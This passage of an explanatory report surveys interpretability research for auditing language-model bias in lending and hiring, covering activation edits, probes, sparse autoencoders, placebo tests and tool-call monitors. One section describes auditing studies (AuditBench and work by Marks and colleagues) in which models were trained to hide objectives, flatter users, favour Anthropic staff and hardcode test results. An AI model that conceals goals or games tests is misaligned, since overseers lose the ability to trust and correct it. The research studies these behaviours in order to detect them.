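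b = ½ (⟨mean of group 1, u⟩ + ⟨mean of group 2, u⟩)

where ⟨x, u⟩ is the position of x along the direction. The edit replaces an activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The edit changes only the component along u. If the group means along u are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves an applicant at 4.4 down by 1.4 and an applicant at 1.8 up by 1.2, so both end up at 3. Later layers then receive the same value along u for both applicants.

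Suppose the remaining computation gives the margin M = a + 0.1p − 2.2, where a measures the ability to repay and p is the position along the race direction. Two applicants with a = 2 differ only in name, which gives one p = 4.4 and the other p = 1.8.

| Treatment of the race direction | First applicant's margin | Second applicant's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 (approved) | −0.02 (denied) |
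| Move both to the midpoint, 3 | 0.10 (approved) | 0.10 (approved) |
| Set both to zero | −0.20 (denied) | −0.20 (denied) |

Setting the position to zero also treats the two alike, but the model then denies both, because the rest of the model normally receives a value around 3. Using the midpoint keeps the activation within the usual range. In preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

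Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit to race and gender together, at every token and every layer. They derived the directions from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and tested the edit on the real résumés. After the edit, gaps on the four open-weight models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

This edit is stronger evidence about ordinary use than steering at strength 40, because the change is much smaller. An applicant at the group mean of 4 moves by 1, which is half the distance between the groups and equals a strength of 0.5 on the steering scale. Changing the name had already shown that these models treated candidates differently. The edit also shows that most of the influence of race and gender passes through one direction for each attribute. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because the edit changed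 average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias.

The researchers measured the cost in general ability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before the edit | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
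| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |

The largest loss was in Gemma-3 12B, the model that Tripathy and Buckmann used for mortgages. A lender would care less about MMLU than about whether the edited model still separates good loans from bad ones, which it would have to test on its own files. Editing also requires access to the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps in three commercial models, could try their remedy only on open ones. Whether a lender may legally edit a model this way is a separate question.

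The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, races other than Black and White, age, and disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others, so an employer that edits race and gender in the model should also rerun its matched applications for age and disability.

### Race subspaces that did not transfer

An edit is much less useful if it stops working when someone reformats the prompt. Nguyen and Tan (2025) encountered this problem in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, invented applications for university places and jobs in which only the name hinted at the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of Black applicants.

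They looked for a subspace, which is a set of many directions, instead of a single one. Their method, distributed alignment search, takes pairs of applicants and learns which part of the activation to swap so that the model behaves as if the names had changed places. For a target applicant t and a source applicant s, the swap gives

h_new = (part of h_t outside the subspace) + (part of h_s inside it)

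The search adjusts the subspace until swaps reproduce the decisions the model makes when the researchers change the name itself. For Gemma, the best subspace did so in 85% of university test cases, compared with about 50% for a random guess. This test is more demanding than a probe because the subspace has to reproduce decisions, not just reveal race. However, the subspace took up 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much information besides race.

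Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving the same profile an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. They averaged this over many profiles and multiplied it by 100 to get a score from 0 to 50. Replacing the contents of the subspace with their average over all races cut Gemma's score by 57% for university admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and by 38% for jobs. The edit also reversed the order of the groups in the university task, where the admission rate after the edit was 62.75% for Black applicants and 57.5% for White applicants.

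Deleting the subspace lowered the university score further, to 2.60. In the hiring task, the score fell to a perfect 0, but only because the model rejected every applicant. Some of the anti-bias instructions had the same effect. A plain request not to discriminate raised Gemma's hiring score from 8.55 to 20.34. Bias scores are therefore hard to interpret without acceptance rates.

They then took the subspace from the university task and used it elsewhere, again replacing its contents with the average.

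| New setting | Bias score before | After | Change in average acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 |
| University applications as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 |
| University applications that state race | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 |

Only the transfer to jobs really worked. With the bulleted list, the score fell because the model's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to about 4%. When the application stated race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging only the race subspace. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

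Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and tested for the same weakness by taking directions from one kind of text and evaluating the edit on another. Their edit still worked, possibly because their setup differed from Nguyen and Tan's in several ways. Their models were roughly four to fourteen times larger, they used one direction per attribute instead of hundreds, and they edited all layers and tokens instead of one layer at the last token. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time. Until somebody does, a lender that switches from paragraphs to a bulleted form should treat the edit as untested and recheck both the gap and the approval rate.

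### Whether race changes a score for competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a person's race, gender or income moved a model's activations along a direction for expertise. They built this direction from sentences such as a claim to have studied a topic for years and an admission of being new to it. This measure is more informative than the distance between two groups' activations, which does not show how the rest of the model uses the difference.

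The direction affects decisions. In a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, steering Gemma-2-2B along it raised the model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 24.8%. In a separate task, users asked questions about their work and described themselves. The internal score differed between groups, but the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. This is consistent with the idea that a model can have biased internals and still produce fair outputs.

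The support is only partial. The paper's text describes racial differences in the internal score, but the caption to the results chart says that differences by race and gender were not significant. The pattern doesn't match a familiar stereotype either, since Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Stating the person's occupation generally reduced the differences. A loan file contains much more relevant information than one sentence about a job, so the differences could be smaller there.

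A model can encode a lot of information that it doesn't use. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked Mistral-7B to predict how American demographic groups answer survey questions. Inside the model, groups with similar opinions lay close together, and a probe on a single attention component came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt, for example one combination of race and religion with another, moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect came from a set of attributes that the model represented relatively poorly. An auditor who ranks attributes by how well a probe can read them could therefore investigate the wrong one.

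Probe scores also need to be compared with what the text alone can predict. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* tested whether probes could distinguish prompts that mentioned demographic details in passing from prompts that hinted the details mattered to the decision. The probes scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. A method that only looked at which words occurred scored 0.82, so most of what the probes recovered was available from the words in the prompt.

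### Features with names

Tripathy and Buckmann also ran sparse autoencoders, which don't require choosing a direction in advance, at four layers of Gemma-3. They looked for features whose activity differed between Black-named and White-named applications after controlling for income, credit score and the other fields. The features that differed most had no obvious connection to race. The researchers suggest that the model represents race across many features, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features is too small.

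Size can't be the whole explanation, because Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used autoencoders of the same width on two Gemma-2 models and found such a feature. They trained a classifier to predict from the features whether a hospital patient was Black or White. The most predictive feature responded to phrases like "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The search may have succeeded because hospital notes contain much more information than a mortgage form with six fields, and a few of them state the patient's race.

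Strengthening this feature raised the share of predictions that a patient would become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the written explanations mentioned race as a reason. As with the mortgage vectors, these results come from artificially strengthening a feature, so they don't show how the models would treat an ordinary note.

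Removing race features, a test closer to ordinary use, gave mixed results. It worked well when the models invented example patients with a given condition. In stories about cocaine abuse, it reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. When the models judged real notes or detailed medical scenarios, removing the race features changed the difference between the yes and no scores by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The instruction did better on these tasks, reducing the racial difference in four of five tests. An internal edit is therefore not always more effective than an instruction, and a feature with a convincing name may account for little of the effect that an auditor wants to remove.

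### Proxies that survive the edit

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes the model mixes race with clinical facts. The neighbourhood fields in the lender's prompt present the same difficulty, because they can indicate either race or property values.

Editing can sometimes separate them. In the earlier formula, M = a + 0.1p − 2.2, suppose that moving an applicant to a neighbourhood with many minority residents lowers the race position p by 2, which lowers the margin M by 0.2. Suppose the move also lowers a by 0.3, because the model links the area with poor repayment. The margin then falls by 0.5 in total. After the midpoint edit, the race position no longer affects the margin, and the same move lowers it by only 0.3. The auditor learns that 0.2 of the effect passed through the race direction and 0.3 did not. That 0.3 may reflect a sound judgement about property or a harmful generalisation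 about the people who live there, and the edit doesn't show which.

Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate. Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and of broadly similar standing, suggested a White one. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Editing the models with directions taken from explicit demographic signals in other texts removed most of the gap. Even with names deleted, the models seem to have inferred race from the college, using the same direction as they do for names.

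Editing a direction isolates race only to the extent that the direction itself does. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race on three open-weight models and found that the probes' directions favoured countries, languages and religions as well as names of groups. One neuron linked to Black identity in Llama-3.1-8B favoured "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". When clinical notes hinted at race indirectly, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin, the matching neurons were tied even more closely to geography. Reversing the selected neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. An edit along such a direction could remove legitimate information about location while missing other traces of race.

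An edit may also remove information the model needs elsewhere. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) sets the goal of cutting an attribute's influence only where the attribute is irrelevant. For example, a lender might want its model to ignore an applicant's name when deciding on a loan but use it when writing to them. The simplest way to do this is to apply the edit only when the model makes the loan decision.

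Testing for surviving proxies requires carefully constructed files, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) offers a usable design. It starts from 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and changes only the final section, on additional information. Each résumé has one neutral version and 30 that suggest one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, at three levels from explicit to subtle and in two wordings, for a total of 620 files. All of them list English as the only language, because earlier studies had identified languages as the main clue in anonymised résumés.

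An employer could run such files through its model with and without the edit. If the gap disappeared for explicit clues but remained for subtle ones, the edit would be working only on the obvious signals. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another study of anonymised résumés, many models showed larger systematic differences between groups when they scored candidates than when they chose between them. An employer that ranks people by score should therefore test the scores, even if its model looks fair in direct comparisons.

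## Tests of interpretability tools where the right answer is known

Suppose the lender's auditor runs a sparse autoencoder on the loan model and finds a feature, labelled "minority neighbourhood", that is active on many denied files. The finding is plausible, but the auditor cannot look up whether it is true. The feature may actually respond to something else that denied files have in common, or it may have no effect on the model's output. To find out how far such tools can be trusted, researchers test them on models they have prepared themselves. They plant a fault and see whether an auditor finds it, or they use a network with nothing to find and see whether the tool still reports something.

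### Searching for planted faults

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers would not want, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the flaw then searched for it, and three found it. The paper's techniques included sparse autoencoders and prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that the same people cannot repeat such a contest once they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to show which tool explained their success.

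*AuditBench* uses 56 models instead of one, and an AI agent instead of human teams. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. To plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, they trained some copies on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many copies then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. The milder method used only examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also penalised replies that did. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, one for each combination of planting and concealing methods.

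The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
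| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't require access to the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue a raw document outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of its reply. None of them helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. These tools also require more control over the model than many customers have. A lender whose provider accepts only ordinary chat messages could not use any of them.

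The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method that reads middle layers as if they were the last one, and a separate model that describes activations in words. On the easiest models, which were document-trained and had the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. This gain is modest, since one extra behaviour found in every run would have added 7.1 points. The tools made almost no difference on chat-trained models with the milder concealment training. After the harsher training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on chat-trained ones. On that last group, no tool, internal or otherwise, added more than 2.1 points.

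Results varied much more in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in conversations about particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about governance and regulation helped it choose what to ask. It succeeded in 14 with the model that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two of the output-only tools.

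The special treatment of Anthropic's researchers is the behaviour most like a problem a lender would face, since the model responds differently to one group of people. No internal tool helped to find it. User sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. A matched-application test could also have found it, but only if somebody had thought to vary the employer.

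The agent did not always reach the right answer, even when it had good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's investigations, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed up these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence.

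These success rates don't reflect false accusations, which matter to a business. A successful run can contain nine of them, and because all 56 models had a planted fault, the main results don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Such narrow training may also leave clearer traces inside a model than a bias absorbed gradually from millions of texts, so internal tools could perform worse on real models.

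### How much an explanation helps the person judging

The agent's trouble with the programming features raises the question of how much a reader gains from an internal explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure this as the improvement in decisions. They compare two quantities:

possible gain = best achievable score with the information − best score without it

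actual gain = judge's score with the explanation − judge's score without it

If guessing gives 50% accuracy and the best possible reading of the evidence gives 80%, the possible gain is 30 points. A judge whose accuracy rises from 60% to 64% after seeing the explanation has an actual gain of 4 points.

Researchers trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test text, one of the two models, picked at random, wrote a continuation. The researchers prompted another language model, Qwen3-14B, to act as a security analyst and judge whether the model that wrote the continuation was toxic. The judge received the text and the continuation, with or without descriptions of the most important sparse-autoencoder features.

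One or two features did not improve the simulated judge's accuracy. Three raised it by 2 points, four by 3 and five by 4 (95% interval 3 to 5). The researchers estimated that three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could have used, but the simulated judge did not use most of it. The wording of its task may have contributed, because it had to say whether the model was "toxic/harmful", and a harmless model can produce something unpleasant when it continues an unpleasant text. Because the judge was simulated, human auditors might do better or worse.

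The evidence that explanations help people make decisions is also weak. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI assistance, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. Without the random highlights as a comparison, the explanations would have seemed clearly helpful.

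### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, along with others that are harder to fix.

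A stricter significance threshold fixes the problem in the salmon study, as it does in a search over many applicant attributes. It does not help when the effect is real but unrelated to what the model learned. For example, a probe can often recover information from a network with random weights, because the network still passes on the words it receives in scrambled form.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on random copies of the network. If T is the result for the real model, such as a probe's accuracy, and the auditor makes B random copies, then

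p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads the applicant's racial group from the lender's model with 94% accuracy, and probes on 3 of 20 random copies do at least as well. The p-value is then 4/21, or 0.19, so the auditor has no good evidence that training gave the model a representation of race. If none of the 20 does as well, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

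*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three published kinds of probe. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but their results on each layer did not differ significantly from those on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. Probes that located place names on the map passed in the final layers of the model Pythia-160M, but the word vectors entering its first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude.

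A surname is likewise present in the lender's prompt from the start, so a successful race probe may show little more than that the prompt contains surnames. The right placebo depends on the claim. Random weights test whether training added anything, and shuffled labels test whether the probe can fit any pattern at all. Tripathy and Buckmann's pairs of names from the same racial group tested whether the difference they measured was larger than what any change of name produces. A copy of the model saved before its later training would show whether that training created the effect. Some of these checks need only one extra run through the model, so the computation required is seldom a good reason to omit them.

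### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation can pass a placebo test even when many others also fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation. They found 85 different parts that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with everything else removed. Each part could be interpreted as a chain of logical steps in an average of 535.8 valid ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

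The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may be milder in language models, which do a great many things at once, but they want to see that demonstrated.

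One cause is redundancy, and it can mislead an auditor who relies on interventions. *The Dead Salmons* works through a minimal case, which translates easily into lending. Imagine a model that copies the applicant's group into two places, A and B, and denies the loan if either copy signals the disfavoured group. For an applicant from that group, two explanations make these predictions:

| What the auditor does | If only A matters | If A and B each suffice | What the model does |
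|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A and removes B | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Removes A and keeps B | Approved | Denied | Denied |
| Removes both | Approved | Approved | Approved |

An auditor who stops after the first row may report that A is the cause. An auditor who removes A alone, then B alone, sees no change either time and may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the applicant's group, even though the group decides the outcome. Removing both reveals the group's effect here, but a model with 1,000 candidate components has 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss the effect if three components each held a copy of the information.

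Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, because changing the activations may lead the model to the answer by a route it does not normally use. Methods that search for the best match between a proposed mechanism and the activations can succeed on random networks if the search is flexible enough. This matters for Nguyen and Tan's large race subspace, which they compared with a random guess. Running the same search on a network with random weights would be a harder test, because it would show how much of the match the search can produce by itself.

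Whether it matters that several explanations fit equally well depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An edit that closes the approval gap on new matched applications is useful even if there are several equally good explanations of why it works. But if the lender tells a rejected applicant that the model acted on savings and not on age, it cannot support that claim when an explanation that includes age fits just as well.

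### Sparse autoencoders, probes and single neurons

The auditor also has to choose what to measure. For an attribute known in advance, a simple probe is hard to beat. Comparisons in 2025 found that sparse-autoencoder features often did worse than probes trained directly on the activations, although the Japanese company Rakuten got the opposite result when it built a detector for personal information. *The Dead Salmons* cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that autoencoders often fail to generalise, and work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders produced apparently meaningful features from random networks. A probe has the advantage of being trained to detect the attribute in question, while an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations as a whole and may discard detail that the auditor needs.

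In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and fine-tuning also often changed models' behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. The autoencoder is most useful for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, as with the model that was biased against AI regulation.

Researchers built autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread their evidence. The essay's best example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in whose last layer almost no neurons made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about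 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately.

Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less, but this does not show whether a neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

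If neurons are readable, an auditor could avoid the approximation errors of an autoencoder, but there may be too many neurons to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous author, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on increased error to 23 open models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

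Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A lender that has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own loan files has both versions and could do the same. For a question about race or sex, though, the lender should probably begin with a probe. If it finds a neuron with one clear function, it still needs to test whether the loan decision depends on that neuron.

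### What to ask of an internal finding

Peer review does not settle whether a finding is sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how a network performed a task. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep a public record of replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and to build shared guidelines from it.

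Their paper already pairs common mistakes with checks. Applied to a claim that the lender's model uses race when it decides on loans, the checks come to roughly this:

| Demand | What the auditor should see | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A placebo | The same analysis on random weights, shuffled labels or names from a single group | An effect of nearly the same size |
| A simple baseline | A matched-application test, a word count and an ordinary probe | The simple method finds as much |
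| A causal test | Changes to the name and to the activations, including combinations of components and unrelated changes of equal size | No change in decisions, or as much change from the unrelated edit |
| Replication | New names, new prompt formats and a second team with its own code | The effect disappears or reverses |

Whether analysing a model's internals was worth paying for often depends on the baseline. If testing 1,400 pairs of applications reveals the same gap in an afternoon, the internal analysis has to add something more, such as a repair or an explanation of why the gap exists. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask that a method beat prompting and fine-tuning, still work when the random starting point changes, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

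A feature labelled "minority applicant" may not activate for some of the names it should respond to, so Lan and colleagues recommend separately measuring how many relevant cases it activates for. They also recommend using random samples of cases rather than hand-picked ones, and reporting the failures. They warn against treating any such checklist as proof of quality, because a study can satisfy every item and still be wrong.

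An auditor with the weights can also build a test with known answers from the lender's own model. The auditor could first use matched applications to check that the model doesn't already have the bias to be planted. The next step would be to make ten copies, train a slight bias into five of them, enough to turn about 2% of one group's approvals into denials, and give all ten to the team that will do the internal analysis. The team's results on the biased copies show how often it misses a fault of realistic size, and its results on the unchanged copies show how often it reports a fault that isn't there.

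## Experiments on diagnosing errors in assistants and agents

An engineer at the lender usually starts from a complaint and a log. Suppose a customer asks the lender's service agent whether her application has gone through. The agent has a tool for looking up applications in the database, but it answers without using the tool and wrongly tells her that she has the loan. The log contains the question and the answer but no database call. It doesn't show whether the model's computation marked the question as one that needed a lookup. If it didn't, clearer instructions might help. If it did and the model still didn't make the call, the engineer may have to force the call.

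### Reading activations before the agent acts

Tatsat and Shater studied this problem in 2026, in a sequel to their paper on language models in finance. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and an NVIDIA dataset of recorded tasks in which an agent calls tools over many steps. They cut each recording just before each action, so their monitor had only what came before it. They used the next action in the recording as the correct answer for whether to call a tool.

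At each step they averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers, passed them through sparse autoencoders published by others, and trained two probes on the resulting features. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk. Looking up data is low risk, writing a file is medium, and sending an email or deleting an account is high.

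On steps kept out of training, the first probe gave these results for GPT-OSS:

| | Probe predicts a tool | Probe predicts no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Step needs a tool | 760 | 267 |
| Step needs no tool | 225 | 741 |

Recall is the share of needed calls that the probe detects, and precision is the share of its "tool" predictions that are right:

recall = 760 / (760 + 267) = 74%

precision = 760 / (760 + 225) = 77%

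The probe was right on 75% of all steps, and the one for Gemma on 71%. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

The risk probe was 90% accurate on GPT-OSS, but 89% of the test actions were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every action low-risk would have been almost as accurate. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, but it rated 17 of the other 20 low-risk.

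Tatsat and Shater then ran GPT-OSS on 760 recorded tasks. It skipped the tool call on 34% of the steps that needed one. When it did call a tool, it named the right one 91% of the time, so its main weakness was failing to make needed calls. The probe flagged about 75% of the skipped calls (roughly 258 of 343). Its recall on all needed calls was almost the same, which suggests that it detects the need for a call about equally well whether or not the agent makes one.

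The probe would also raise false alarms. The published rates imply that the agent correctly made no call on about 870 steps. If the probe wrongly predicted a tool on 23% of those, as it did in the earlier test, it would produce about 200 false alarms alongside the 258 correct ones. An engineer who followed up every alarm would find that more than two in five were false.

Probes trained on the raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder, predicted better on the held-out steps, reaching 82% for GPT-OSS and 81% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because an engineer can inspect its features. But the features that matter most for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and, for Gemma, "high-freq common words, punctuation", which don't tell the engineer why the agent skipped the database. Gemma's risk features are easier to interpret,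 since most concern passwords and logins. A classifier that reads only the prompt's text might detect much of this too, but the study doesn't include one.

To check that the features mattered, the researchers set the highest-ranked ones to zero and reran the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on four steps, while removing 200 changed the Gemma probe's prediction on one. This ablation changed only the probe's input, so it tests the monitor rather than the agent's decision. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave interventions on the agent to future work.

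They also tested the probes, without retraining, on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The tool-need probe was correct on 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. The error rates they report for the agents imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so a monitor that always predicted "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe. The risk probes matched the assigned risk level less than half the time. In one share-trading task, the GPT-OSS risk probe rated all five steps high-risk, including a lookup of account information. A lender that wanted such a monitor would have to train and calibrate it on logs from its own agent.

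### When the signal is there but the call is not

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the engineer's two possible faults. They gave four small open-weight models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it got at least one of ten attempts wrong without it. The models either called the tool when they didn't need it or failed to call it when they did on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions.

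The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a tool was needed and another to detect whether the model was about to call one. Both were often accurate. But in the late layers at the last token, where the model settles on its next word, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a strong signal of need there implied little about whether the model would call a tool. When the researchers traced individual errors in two of the models, the need probe was usually right but the model acted against it, which the paper's title calls the "knowing-doing gap".

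"Knowing" may be too strong a word, since the need probe may only detect the longer numbers and extra operations in hard arithmetic problems. It worked less well on factual questions, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty. The evidence on the call direction is firmer, because Cheng and colleagues steered along it in two models. After trying several steering strengths, they reversed at least 94% of the wrong arithmetic decisions and between 66% and 99% of the wrong factual ones. The Barclays study lacks this kind of test on the agent's own decision.

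They then tried a repair that used the need probe. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, they forced the call, and otherwise they blocked it. For comparison, the last column below shows the mismatch that would result from never calling a tool, calculated from their full set of questions.

| Model and task | Mismatch before | After the repair | If the model never called |
|---|---|---|---|
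| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The repair beats the simple rule every time, although most of the large gain for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic comes from making fewer tool calls. The figures measure how well tool calls match the definition of need, and an agent can call the right tool and still give a wrong answer.

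*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured answers in 18 test environments, using several open-weight models. A probe read the activations before the model began to write, and its result determined the opening sentence of the reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". The models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost 1.7% in accuracy. The best prompt-based method saved only 4.2% of calls at a similar accuracy. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described calls without making them.

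Making fewer unnecessary calls would save the lender money, but the customer got a wrong answer because the assistant didn't make a call it needed. If every question about an application's status needs a lookup, a few lines of ordinary code can require one. A probe is more useful when the need for a lookup varies between questions and nobody can write a rule for it.

### Detecting a wrong call

An agent can also call a tool wrongly, for example by entering a monthly income in a field for annual income. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained classifiers on last-layer activations to detect such calls. The Amazon researchers built agents for tasks such as loan calculations and unit conversions, and counted a call as wrong if the function or its inputs differed from a reference. An alternative method,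 which needed only outputs, ran the agent three times on the same request and checked whether the calls agreed.

| Model | Activation classifier: precision, recall | Repeated runs: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.45 |

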